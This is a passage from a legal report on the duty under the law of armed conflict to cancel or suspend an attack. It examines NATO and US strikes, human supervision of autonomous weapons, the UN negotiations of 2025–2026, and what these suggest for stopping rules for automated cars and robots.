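Quéguiner applies this to US attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003. American forces reportedly had fairly strong evidence that some high-ranking figure was in a building, but did not know who. They also located leaders by tracing satellite phones, which may change hands. Quéguiner argues that if an attack is aimed at a particular person, the attacker must know that person's name and function. A commander could object that a meeting of senior officers is a lawful target whoever attends, but this objection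 fails if the attacker isn't sure the people inside are officers.

The law doesn't set a percentage for the certainty required. A percentage would be hard to apply, partly because a commander may have an informant's report, an intercepted call and a blurred image, with no record of how often such a combination has been right. The required certainty also depends on what is at stake. Neuman expects more checking if a mistake would endanger more civilians, and less if the chance to attack is brief and the intelligence reliable. The expected-cost rule works similarly, because its threshold depends on the losses on each side of the decision.

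A fixed percentage could also make routine errors look acceptable. If the law required 90% certainty and commanders made 1,000 attacks, each based on a perfectly calibrated estimate of exactly 90%, about 100 would hit an unlawful target and still meet the standard. But without a number, two commanders can reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and it is hard to show afterwards that either was unreasonable.

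### Whether the attacker must keep looking

Lawyers can read Article 57 as requiring an attacker either to keep looking for signs of a mistake during the attack or only to react to signs that appear. The wording of paragraph 2(b) favours the second reading. "Becomes apparent" describes evidence that emerges, and the drafters put "do everything feasible to verify" in the planners' duty but not in this one. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, people other than the planners are similarly expected to act "should information come to their attention".

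Practical considerations also support this reading. Jensen describes Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who can't see the target through bad weather and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. A duty to keep looking would achieve little in that case. Also, a drone that watches one target until impact can't protect troops elsewhere during that time.

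The best argument for a duty to keep looking comes from the first paragraph of Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, this care requires "situational awareness at all times" in cyber operations. Neuman also describes precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. If attackers only had to react to what they saw, they could avoid the duty to stop by switching off a camera.

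A duty to keep looking is the more convincing reading of the article as a whole, provided that it requires only what is feasible and applies only while someone can still act on what they see. The pilot above the clouds would have to do very little, while an aircrew with good sensors circling a building for half an hour would have to do much more.

### Apparent to whom

It is also unclear whether the mistake must be apparent to the person acting, or whether it is enough that it would be apparent to a reasonable person in the same position. The first test has the advantage of judging people on what they knew. An investigator who can replay a video for a week will notice things that a pilot could easily miss in two seconds. After the Second World War, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because it accepted that he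 had honestly believed, on the information he had, that Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

However, this test rewards inattention, because a gunner who never looks at the screen would never have to stop. The ICTY used a more objective test in its 2003 *Galić* judgment, although it was deciding a different question: whether an attacker should have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

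The reasonable-person test seems better for deciding whether an attack should have stopped. It doesn't have to rely on hindsight, because the reasonable person has only the information and the few seconds that the attacker had. An individual's actual knowledge matters more when a court decides whether to punish them. Neither test is easy to apply when the information is split between people, for example if one has the target's coordinates and another has the list of hospitals.

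### Three attacks

Official inquiries into three attacks provide enough detail to test the rule. For the two in Yugoslavia, the ICTY committee was advising on whether to open a criminal investigation, a narrower question than whether NATO had taken every precaution. CBS News reported that the committee did not interview the people who directed or carried out the bombing.

| Attack | When the problem was visible | Who could stop | How long stopping took |
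|---|---|---|---|
| Grdelica bridge, first bomb | Less than 1 s before impact, according to NATO | The person guiding the bomb | Too late to divert it |
| Grdelica bridge, second bomb | Before release | The same person | The attack continued |
| Djakovica convoy | By about 12:40, when someone raised a doubt | Aircrews and commanders | About 20 minutes until the order to suspend |
| Kunduz hospital | 2:07, from the coordinates; 2:20, from a telephone call | The aircrew and headquarters | Headquarters understood 17 minutes after the call, when firing had already ended |

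#### The Grdelica railway bridge

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in Serbia's Grdelica gorge with two guided bombs. Both hit a passenger train. The ICTY committee reported at least ten deaths, and Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia: "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) gives 12.

The committee accepted that the bridge was a military objective, so only the third ground, excessive civilian harm, could have required the attack to stop. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the person guiding the first bomb was concentrating on the aim point and saw the train less than a second before impact. A critic calculated that NATO had shown a sped-up version of the cockpit video, which made the available time look shorter. The committee replied that even on the critic's figures, the person guiding the bomb probably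 had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

In that time, a very alert operator might have been able to steer the bomb away, but nobody could count on it. Attacking when no train was due would have been a better precaution against the first bomb's effects, if NATO could find that out. Mary Robinson, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked whether anyone should bomb a bridge without being able to tell if civilian buses were on it.

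The second bomb is harder to defend. The crew knew that the first had hit a train, but circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. According to Clark, smoke and cloud then covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward into the path of the second bomb. Amnesty International argues that NATO should have suspended the attack once it was clear that the first bomb had struck civilians.

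In the crew's defence, they aimed away from where they thought the train was, and the bridge was still a lawful target. But they had seen the train, so even the narrower reading, which only requires attackers to react, would have required them to reconsider. The published accounts give no reason why the bridge had to be destroyed within minutes. If there was none, NATO would have lost little by suspending the attack, and might have saved some of the people who survived the first strike. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second release was reckless, but they all recommended against an investigation.

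#### The Djakovica convoy

Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles on roads near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing about 70 to 75 civilians. According to the committee's report, aircrew identified a large convoy as military at 12:16 and began to bomb it at 12:19. At about 12:40, someone raised a doubt because Serbian forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. At around 13:00, an order was given to suspend the attack until the target had been verified. Quéguiner reports that NATO then sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look more closely, and cancelled the attack when it learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles.

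The committee concluded that the attack had stopped as soon as the crews became aware of civilians. By its own timeline, about 20 minutes passed between the doubt and the order to stop. Both can be true, because the doubt was about the convoy's unusual size, which doesn't show that civilians are present. But if a reasonable doubt is enough to require suspension, as in the Australian example, 20 minutes is a long time. One aircraft dropped three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45, so some may have fallen after the doubt arose.

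The crews had a poor view. They were flying at several hundred miles an hour, above the range of Yugoslav air defences, and in most of the aircraft one person had to both fly and identify the target. The vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, though NATO said they appeared military to the naked eye. According to one report, a British pilot had warned that the convoy contained only tractors and civilians, but the committee found no other source that confirmed this.

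The committee thought the crews could have benefited from viewing the convoy from a lower altitude early on, but did not find them or their commanders reckless enough for criminal charges. That finding does not rule out a breach of the duty to verify. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly when they stopped, but might still be liable because they should have had doubts before the first wave. NATO later told its pilots not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that NATO recognised its earlier precautions had been insufficient.

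#### The Kunduz hospital

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew believed they were attacking a building several hundred metres away where Taliban fighters had been reported. The account below follows the findings that General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, presented that November. The conflict was between governments and armed groups, so the customary duties applied and Additional Protocol I did not.

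The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of sites it must not attack. The aircraft then moved away from its planned orbit because of a missile threat. At its new position, the target's coordinates led its sensors to an open field, so the crew chose the nearest large building that matched a verbal description. When the aircraft moved back, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the one it had chosen, where it saw no hostile activity.

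At 2:07, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram and said it was about to fire. Headquarters had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Firing began at 2:08. At 2:20, MSF telephoned an officer at Bagram to say that its hospital was under attack. Headquarters staff did not realize the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing.

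The mistake may never have been apparent to the crew, but a reasonable crew would probably have stopped to ask why the coordinates pointed to a different building. At headquarters, the call at 2:20 was strong evidence of an error, and comparing the coordinates with the list would have confirmed it. Headquarters staff believed that troops on the ground urgently needed air support, which may explain why the staff did not order an immediate halt. But the gunship was firing at the wrong building, so suspending the attack would not have deprived those troops of protection.

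An AC-130 fires many separate rounds, and its crew can stop within seconds of an order. Understanding the message and passing it on therefore took up the 17 minutes after MSF's call. The customary rule requires "everything feasible", and it seems feasible for headquarters to have told the crew to pause while someone checked the list.

According to MSF's own review, the attack lasted about an hour, with further calls and messages to military and government contacts during that time. The charity eventually counted 42 dead. The full US investigation, published with redactions in April 2016, concluded that the crew and others had not known they were attacking a hospital, but that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

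## Autonomous weapons and the duty to stop after launch

The gunship crew over Kunduz could have stopped firing within seconds if headquarters had told them they had the wrong building. When a weapon chooses its own target, there may be nobody in that crew's position. This creates a problem for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack:

1. The duty begins when it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful.
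2. After launch, the weapon may be the only thing that can sense the target.
3. The law binds people, not machines, so an error that only the weapon senses isn't apparent to anyone the law binds.
4. Therefore people must keep watching the weapon, or the duty will never begin.

Nearly everyone accepts that the law binds people. Lawyers disagree about how much checking people may leave to a machine. Whether a person can also see the target depends on the weapon.

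### Choosing a weapon that nobody can watch

In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon can't excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If the duty to stop depended only on what an attacker happened to see, an army could escape it by buying weapons that send no information back. If a remotely operated drone could hit the same target and let its pilot call off the strike, the attacker may have to use the drone. An army that has two suitable autonomous weapons may have to use the one that its operators can switch off quickly. A person makes these choices before launch, so the law can bind that person even if nobody sees the target later.

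A gunner chooses where an artillery shell will land, and it usually arrives within a minute or two. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that targets enemy radars, can search for two and a half hours, according to a source cited in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). These differences weaken one objection to a duty to stop after launch, which is that artillery shells are legal even though nobody can recall them.

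Suppose, with an invented rate, that each minute brings a 0.1% chance of a lasting change that would make the strike unlawful, such as refugees moving into the radar's compound. Over a one-minute flight the risk is 0.1%. Over 150 minutes it is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14%.

For the shell, a check at launch is almost as good as a check at impact, but for the munition it is much worse.

The ICRC therefore wants users, before they activate a weapon, to assess every strike it might make anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. This is realistic only under tight limits, such as a small area without civilians, a short period and few strikes. The ICRC would also restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars, which would exclude a civilian lorry that soldiers are using temporarily.

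How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that starts at activation, so the duty would cover all the hours the weapon spends searching for a target. Sari also cites the view that a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a selected target. On that view, the duty to cancel might cover just the last few seconds, although the general duty of constant care would still apply earlier. The ICRC's reading makes more sense for a duty to stop, because there is seldom time to correct an error once a munition has started its final dive.

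### Watching a weapon and being able to stop it

According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. One example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun or missile launcher that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles. Its user can cancel or suspend an attack.

To supervise a weapon after launch, an operator needs information from it and a way to send it orders. The operator could still order a munition that sends no video to stop if headquarters learned about the error from someone else, as it did in Kunduz when MSF telephoned. But if the munition can't receive orders, the operator can't stop it even after seeing the mistake on video. The ICRC wants designs that allow users to monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. An enemy may jam the connection, so a weapon also needs a rule for what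 to do when it loses contact.

#### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The duty to cancel protects civilians and doesn't cover an attacker's own warplanes, but the shootings are useful evidence of how well people can supervise a fast weapon.

On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired and killed both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They had queried the aircraft's identification system and got no reply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had. They were trained to react quickly and trust the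 system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot crew had a minute, much longer than the 1.2 s that remained in Tempe when the software registered an emergency, but they had little independent evidence to check the label against. A minute might have been enough if they had had a direct link to a headquarters that was tracking the Tornado. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

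On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had received an order only to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people in charge didn't understand that the order would lead the system to fire.

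A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the operating procedure for Patriot batteries was largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement. It also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile. At that ratio, even a very low error rate could be expected to lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft.

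Keeping a person at the screen is not enough to make the duty to stop effective. If everything on the screen comes from the software that made the mistake, the person may not notice it.

### What a weapon can detect by itself

When nobody can intervene, the remaining safeguard is a mechanism in the weapon that ends the attack. The Harpy has one. According to Sari's summary of the manufacturer's description, the Harpy flies to a set area, circles, and compares any radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives at the transmitter. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

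This looks like compliance with a duty to stop, but the Harpy is responding to the loss of a signal, which says little about whether the target is lawful. If the munition works as described, it would respond as follows:

| Situation at the target | Is a strike lawful? | What the Harpy does |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy crew switches off its radar to hide | Usually yes | Breaks off |
| A civilian radar whose signal matches the library keeps transmitting | No | Strikes |
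| An enemy radar keeps transmitting with a crowd of refugees beside it | Probably not | Strikes |

The Harpy's targets are relatively easy to identify because it recognises a hostile radar by the signal that makes the radar a target, whereas a camera-guided weapon must rely on appearance. The Spice-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, uses software that learns in advance what a type of target looks like. As Sari points out, the learned features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the bomb's reliability depends on how closely the two correspond.

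The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have converted for their own use. Fleeing civilians may drive trucks of the same shape. A confidence threshold wouldn't reliably prevent the weapon from striking them, because a clear image of the civilians' truck could score highly.

Losing a target doesn't have to end an attack. Rafael has reportedly left it to each user's rules of engagement whether a Spice-250 that can't find its assigned target may attack another, so one army could require the weapon to stop while another lets it choose a new target.

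Timers are a much older safeguard. A 1907 treaty on naval mines required some designs to become harmless once the user lost control of them, and many modern mines and submunitions have a mechanism that destroys or disables them after a set period. A timer limits how long a weapon can make mistakes, but it doesn't detect them. A two-hour timer won't stop a munition that mistakes a school bus for a target after ten minutes. The ICRC therefore holds that no technical feature, including self-deactivation, fulfils the duty to take precautions by itself.

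#### The US directive

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 comes closer to a general duty to stop. Sari cites the current version, from January 2023, which requires tests to ensure that weapons complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before it continues. The 2012 version mentioned only the time limit.

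The rule gives the weapon two reasonable responses to a problem, but the weapon has to detect the problem first. Time and position are easy to measure. If a munition has two hours to search a 10 km square, a clock can end the mission when the time runs out. But if it misidentifies a civilian truck after 20 minutes inside the square, it is still within both limits. Striking the truck arguably breaks the rule because it contradicts the operator's intentions, but the weapon could not detect this unless a sensor reading contradicted the label. The directive is also an internal policy, so the department can change it without consulting other countries.

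### Whether software may make the legal checks

The ICRC accepts that a machine can perform technical tasks in an attack, but insists that people must determine whether the attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgement. Since nobody chooses the target after activation, the user has to assess the attack's legality beforehand.

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks this misunderstands what verification involves. An attacker has to gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the target falls into a lawful category, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one that was checked. An operator who launches a Harpy can decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but can't confirm a particular radar because the munition hasn't found one yet. The weapon therefore has to do some of the verification after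 activation.

Sari argues that if people had to make every legal determination before launch, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. The ICRC would prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the others.

Sari's objection is weaker when the possible targets are known. Suppose an uninhabited stretch of desert contains 12 enemy radars and nothing else that could match the weapon's target profile. A commander who has checked all 12 doesn't need to know which one the weapon will strike. These are roughly the conditions the ICRC wants to require. If a civilian radar could arrive by lorry during the search, the earlier check no longer covers everything the weapon might hit, and Sari is right that someone or something has to keep checking.

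Sari writes about the duty to verify a target, not the duty to cancel an attack. The two are connected because a weapon that keeps verifying its target after launch can detect evidence that the original identification was wrong.

#### The case against requiring a human

Several lawyers whom Sari cites deny that the law requires a person to make these checks at the moment of attack. Tim McFarland finds no explicit rule that a human must directly complete a step in the targeting process. William Boothby calls Article 57(2) "agnostic" about whether a human takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli accepts that planners can be far from an attack in time and distance if they define its parameters and make sure the machine has the information to apply them.

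This view fits the wording of the duty to cancel quite well, because paragraph 2(b) doesn't specify who must stop the attack. But Damian Copeland points to other words in the treaty, such as "doubt", that seem to imply human thought. "Apparent" could be another. At the opposite extreme, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't exercise the discretion the law requires.

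A commander can meet at least part of the duty by programming the weapon in advance to stop when it detects certain evidence, such as a person within 50 m of the target. The commander remains legally responsible. Such programming answers the argument that the duty can never begin without someone watching, but only for errors that somebody anticipated and the sensors can detect. If nobody trained the software to recognise a red cross on a roof, the weapon could photograph the emblem clearly and still attack.

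#### Three ways to comply after launch

Some duties arise only once the weapon has selected a target, because no one can estimate civilian harm without knowing where it will strike. Sari describes three ways to meet these duties.

The weapon can send what it has found to a person, who then weighs the civilian harm against the military advantage. This keeps human judgement, but slows the attack and requires a working connection. Alternatively, the weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that the rule requiring this assessment is among the hardest to apply, and that current AI lacks the sophistication for it. The remaining option is to program the weapon to disengage as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, so that it doesn't have to make the assessment.

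A weapon that disengages at the first sign of civilians has a very low halt threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finds 100 military targets, 10 of which have civilians nearby. Its software detects the civilians at 9 of the 10 and wrongly reports civilians at 18 of the other 90. The weapon breaks off 27 times and strikes 73 targets, one of them with civilians nearby. The attacker loses a fifth of the strikes that would have posed no risk to civilians.

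Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the target. An army can attack a radar again the next day, but a ship that stops firing at an incoming missile may lose its crew. Sari also warns that avoiding all damage to civilian property will be harder for a weapon than avoiding civilians. A munition that disengaged near any house would be almost useless in a town, though the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and their property anyway.

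According to Sari, people must take part in verifying a target if it is feasible and they would do it more reliably than the machine. But if their involvement would take so long that the military advantage almost disappeared, Sari would allow the weapon to do the entire check, provided that it verified targets reliably enough and the military benefit of using it outweighed the likely harm to civilians.

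If "feasible" meant only feasible with the weapon used, an army could benefit under this test from building weapons too fast for anyone to supervise. The ICRC's rule about alternatives usefully corrects this by also requiring the army to consider whether a slower weapon could have done the job. A slower weapon is often available for attacking a parked vehicle, though there may be none that can stop an incoming missile.

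### The UN text on deactivation

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for a possible new instrument. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block wording that most others support.

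The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It lists measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control. One is to make sure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

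Because this clause says "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall could satisfy it by having a timer, even though a timer can't detect a wrong target. The ICRC wants human supervision and timely deactivation wherever feasible. Where they aren't feasible, it would also permit some weapons that nobody can stop, but would require them to self-destruct or self-neutralise.

Other measures in the December draft partly make up for this weakness. Under these, a human should assess the legal obligations, and the weapon should operate within a defined perimeter and only against military objects. The weapon also shouldn't be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. These measures lower the risk of a wrong strike, but none requires a way to stop one already under way.

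By June 2026, according to Sari, the draft required human judgement and control, though not necessarily constant direct control. It also excluded weapons whose users had determined the specific target or group of targets. In a working paper published before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called on states to keep the existing elements. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature.

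#### The elements adopted in September

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told delegates that the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The delegate did not say which paragraphs, so the December wording on deactivation may have been changed or removed.

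On the last day of the talks, the chair said that a weapon counts as autonomous if people choose only a category of target and the weapon selects which members to attack, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition excludes a weapon that attacks a particular enemy formation chosen by people. By that test, the Harpy is autonomous, because its operator chooses hostile radars in general and the munition selects the particular radar.

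Türkiye accepted the elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control at every phase. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how people should control its weapons. Governments can therefore agree on "control" while disagreeing about whether anyone must be able to stop a weapon after launch.

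#### The review conference

Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to go further. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Most countries at the conference supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

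The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a decision to develop an instrument over the next two years. The experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for such negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

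Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. An attacker who learns that a munition is heading for the wrong target must therefore already stop it if possible. The new instrument could also require armies to use weapons that they can still stop at that point.

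## What the duty to cancel or suspend offers to civilian rules

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to stop if the target turns out to be the wrong one. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping has no such rule. Researchers have already applied one idea from the weapons debate to driving, but it isn't the duty to stop.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. It won wide support in the debate on autonomous weapons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, objected that lawmakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. They set two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

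Tracking means that the machine responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. A machine that meets this condition would detect any children at a target and change its behaviour, and it would not report children who were not there. A machine can give correct answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted its photographs correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

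Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the machine understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

The 2018 paper ends by applying both conditions to self-driving cars. A car should follow all traffic rules and some unwritten customs of the road. If it can't deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane might keep it under meaningful human control. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to convoys of lorries. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) applied it to roads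 that automated cars share with human drivers.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, come closest to proposing a duty to halt. They discuss a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. By their account, he had not responded to several requests to take the wheel. They argue that the car should have acted on his general wish to arrive safely, for instance by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. It could have done this without detecting the lorry, because it only needed to notice that he wasn't responding. On this view, more automation can mean more human control, because the car does what people want when nobody is touching the controls.

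They also suggest that a car should obey an immediate instruction, such as a press on the accelerator, only if it doesn't conflict with a more general aim, such as getting home safely. This depends on correct identification. The Cruise car in San Francisco had the immediate aim of leaving the lane, but its software had lost track of the woman underneath, so it could not have detected a conflict.

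Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, suggests that the Cruise crash may illustrate the risks of following traffic rules too rigidly. Exponent instead points to misidentification. Suryana considers earlier work on meaningful human control of cars mainly conceptual, and turns human reasons into a software layer that scores a car's possible paths. In simulator experiments, driving data captured some aspects of tracking, but Suryana could not infer tracing from behaviour alone. A regulator therefore couldn't confirm on a test track that anyone understands a car's limits and feels responsible for them.

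Meaningful human control also leaves open which reasons the machine should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under such control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that the machine must respond to normative reasons, those that really count in favour of an action. Otherwise, a robotaxi that endangered pedestrians to keep to its schedule could be responding faithfully to its operator's reasons. Control in this sense doesn't create a duty to stop, so the law has to impose one.

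Neither the 2018 paper nor Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's paper discusses the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The comparison below between that duty and rules for cars and robots is this report's own, and only the reasoning given here supports it.

### The transfer argument

The case for carrying the duty over runs as follows:

1. A machine can do grave harm by acting on an identification that it made earlier.
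2. That identification can prove wrong while the action is under way.
3. Whoever can still stop the action must then do so.
4. Nobody can do so unless the machine or a person can notice the error and halt the action in time.
5. Therefore designers must build in the ability to notice and to stop.

When a machine has misidentified its target, the argument applies almost unchanged, because the machine was acting only on that identification. A robot already holding a heavy part above somebody is an exception, because it should neither let go nor simply freeze.

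The premises need revising for obstacles, because the danger doesn't depend on the label alone. The broader assumption that the car's path will stay clear can prove wrong. The duty to stop is also too narrow, because the trip is still lawful and steering aside may be safer than stopping. For obstacles, the duty should be to avoid the harm, usually by braking.

Nobody breaks a duty by failing to stop a machine that can't be stopped, so if the duty didn't extend to design, a manufacturer could escape it by building such machines. The ICRC deals with this problem in war by looking at the earlier choice of weapon. Tracing, which links responsibility to earlier choices, supports the same answer. A drunk driver may be unable to react in time, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a manufacturer that sells a car too fast for its own sensors is responsible for that earlier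 choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

The conclusion is still slightly too strong, because a designer can also make the error harmless. A robot too weak to injure anyone doesn't need to detect that it is gripping a person's hand. The argument supports either building in the ability to stop or limiting the machine's speed, force or surroundings so that a wrong identification can't do serious harm.

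### Lessons that carry over

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after the attack has begun. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and that instructions issued beforehand are not enough. By the same reasoning, a machine should check again as it approaches an object, even if it passed its safety tests and identified the object correctly at the start. Suppose a robot arm takes 2 s to reach a parcel. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 3.2 m in that time, but only 16 cm between checks if the machine checks ten times a second. Machines whose cameras already run continuously can do this with little extra effort.

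Protection in case of doubt means that the machine stops unless it has evidence that an object isn't a person, rather than waiting for evidence that it is. This presumption is sensible for a gripper, but it has to be weaker on the road, because excessive caution causes its own problems. Suryana's examples include cars that leave very large gaps or follow a cyclist for a long distance on a narrow road. The car should therefore assume that an unidentified object may be a person who may move, but decide how hard to brake by weighing the harm of a false stop against the harm of a missed danger. The presumption doesn't help when the machine is confident but wrong.

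Civilian rules already distinguish suspending from cancelling, and in one respect they do it better than Article 57, which doesn't specify when to do each. The lane-keeping regulation specifies the types of stop after which a car may move again by itself. In the Australian military example, however, the restart depends on the reason for stopping, because the aircrew suspends the attack over a doubt that headquarters may be able to resolve. If a car's restart also depended on the reason, a car that had braked in an emergency and then lost track of a person beside it would need someone's permission to move.

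An attacker with two suitable weapons may have to choose the one that can be switched off quickly. An employer buying a robot could face a similar duty. If one arm needs 0.8 s to stop and another 0.3 s, a person walking towards them covers 1.28 m before the first stops and 0.48 m before the second does. The second arm may be the better choice even if it packs slightly fewer boxes. A car's operator can drive more slowly, which is cheaper than buying another car. The machine must be able to stop safely, so a humanoid that falls over when it halts would not satisfy the duty.

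### Differences between war and civilian life

A wrong identification removes the justification an attacker needs for intending harm, whereas someone travelling by car intends no harm, so the trip stays lawful if the software mislabels a carrier bag. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the law of war permits force against lawful targets but doesn't require it. That law lets a soldier hold fire for any reason. They object to autonomous weapons partly because these weapons would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. A car has less freedom to hold back than a soldier, because stopping on a rail crossing or across a fire station's exit can kill someone. A picking robot is closer to the soldier, since it can nearly always leave an object where it is.

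Military advantage has no civilian counterpart. The law of war lets a commander accept some expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with that advantage. Under a similar traffic rule, a robotaxi company could argue that a million punctual trips outweigh a pedestrian's life. The word "feasible" raises a milder form of the same problem, because it lets attackers weigh military considerations. A civilian rule should be based on what is physically possible and the danger to other people, and give little or no weight to delay and lost output.

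An error that investigators consider excusable in an air attack is not a suitable benchmark for a robotaxi, because the law allows armies to expose civilians to dangers that no traffic authority would license. Consent can't fully explain this difference, since neither road users nor most civilians in a war have accepted the risks of war. Pedestrians accept some risk when they cross a road, but they expect drivers to brake for them.

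The duty in Article 57 binds people, but civilian rules can also govern a machine's design. A regulator can require a braking rate or a separate scanner before a machine goes on sale, and can require the machine to halt on its own. This avoids the main difficulty with autonomous weapons, that nobody may be watching when the error becomes detectable. But a design rule covers only the errors that somebody anticipated, so people are still needed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a gap in which a manufacturer knows a car's limits but uses its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver, who accepts it while overestimating what the car can do. Civilian rules should therefore name someone who understands the machine's limits and has the authority to keep it stopped.

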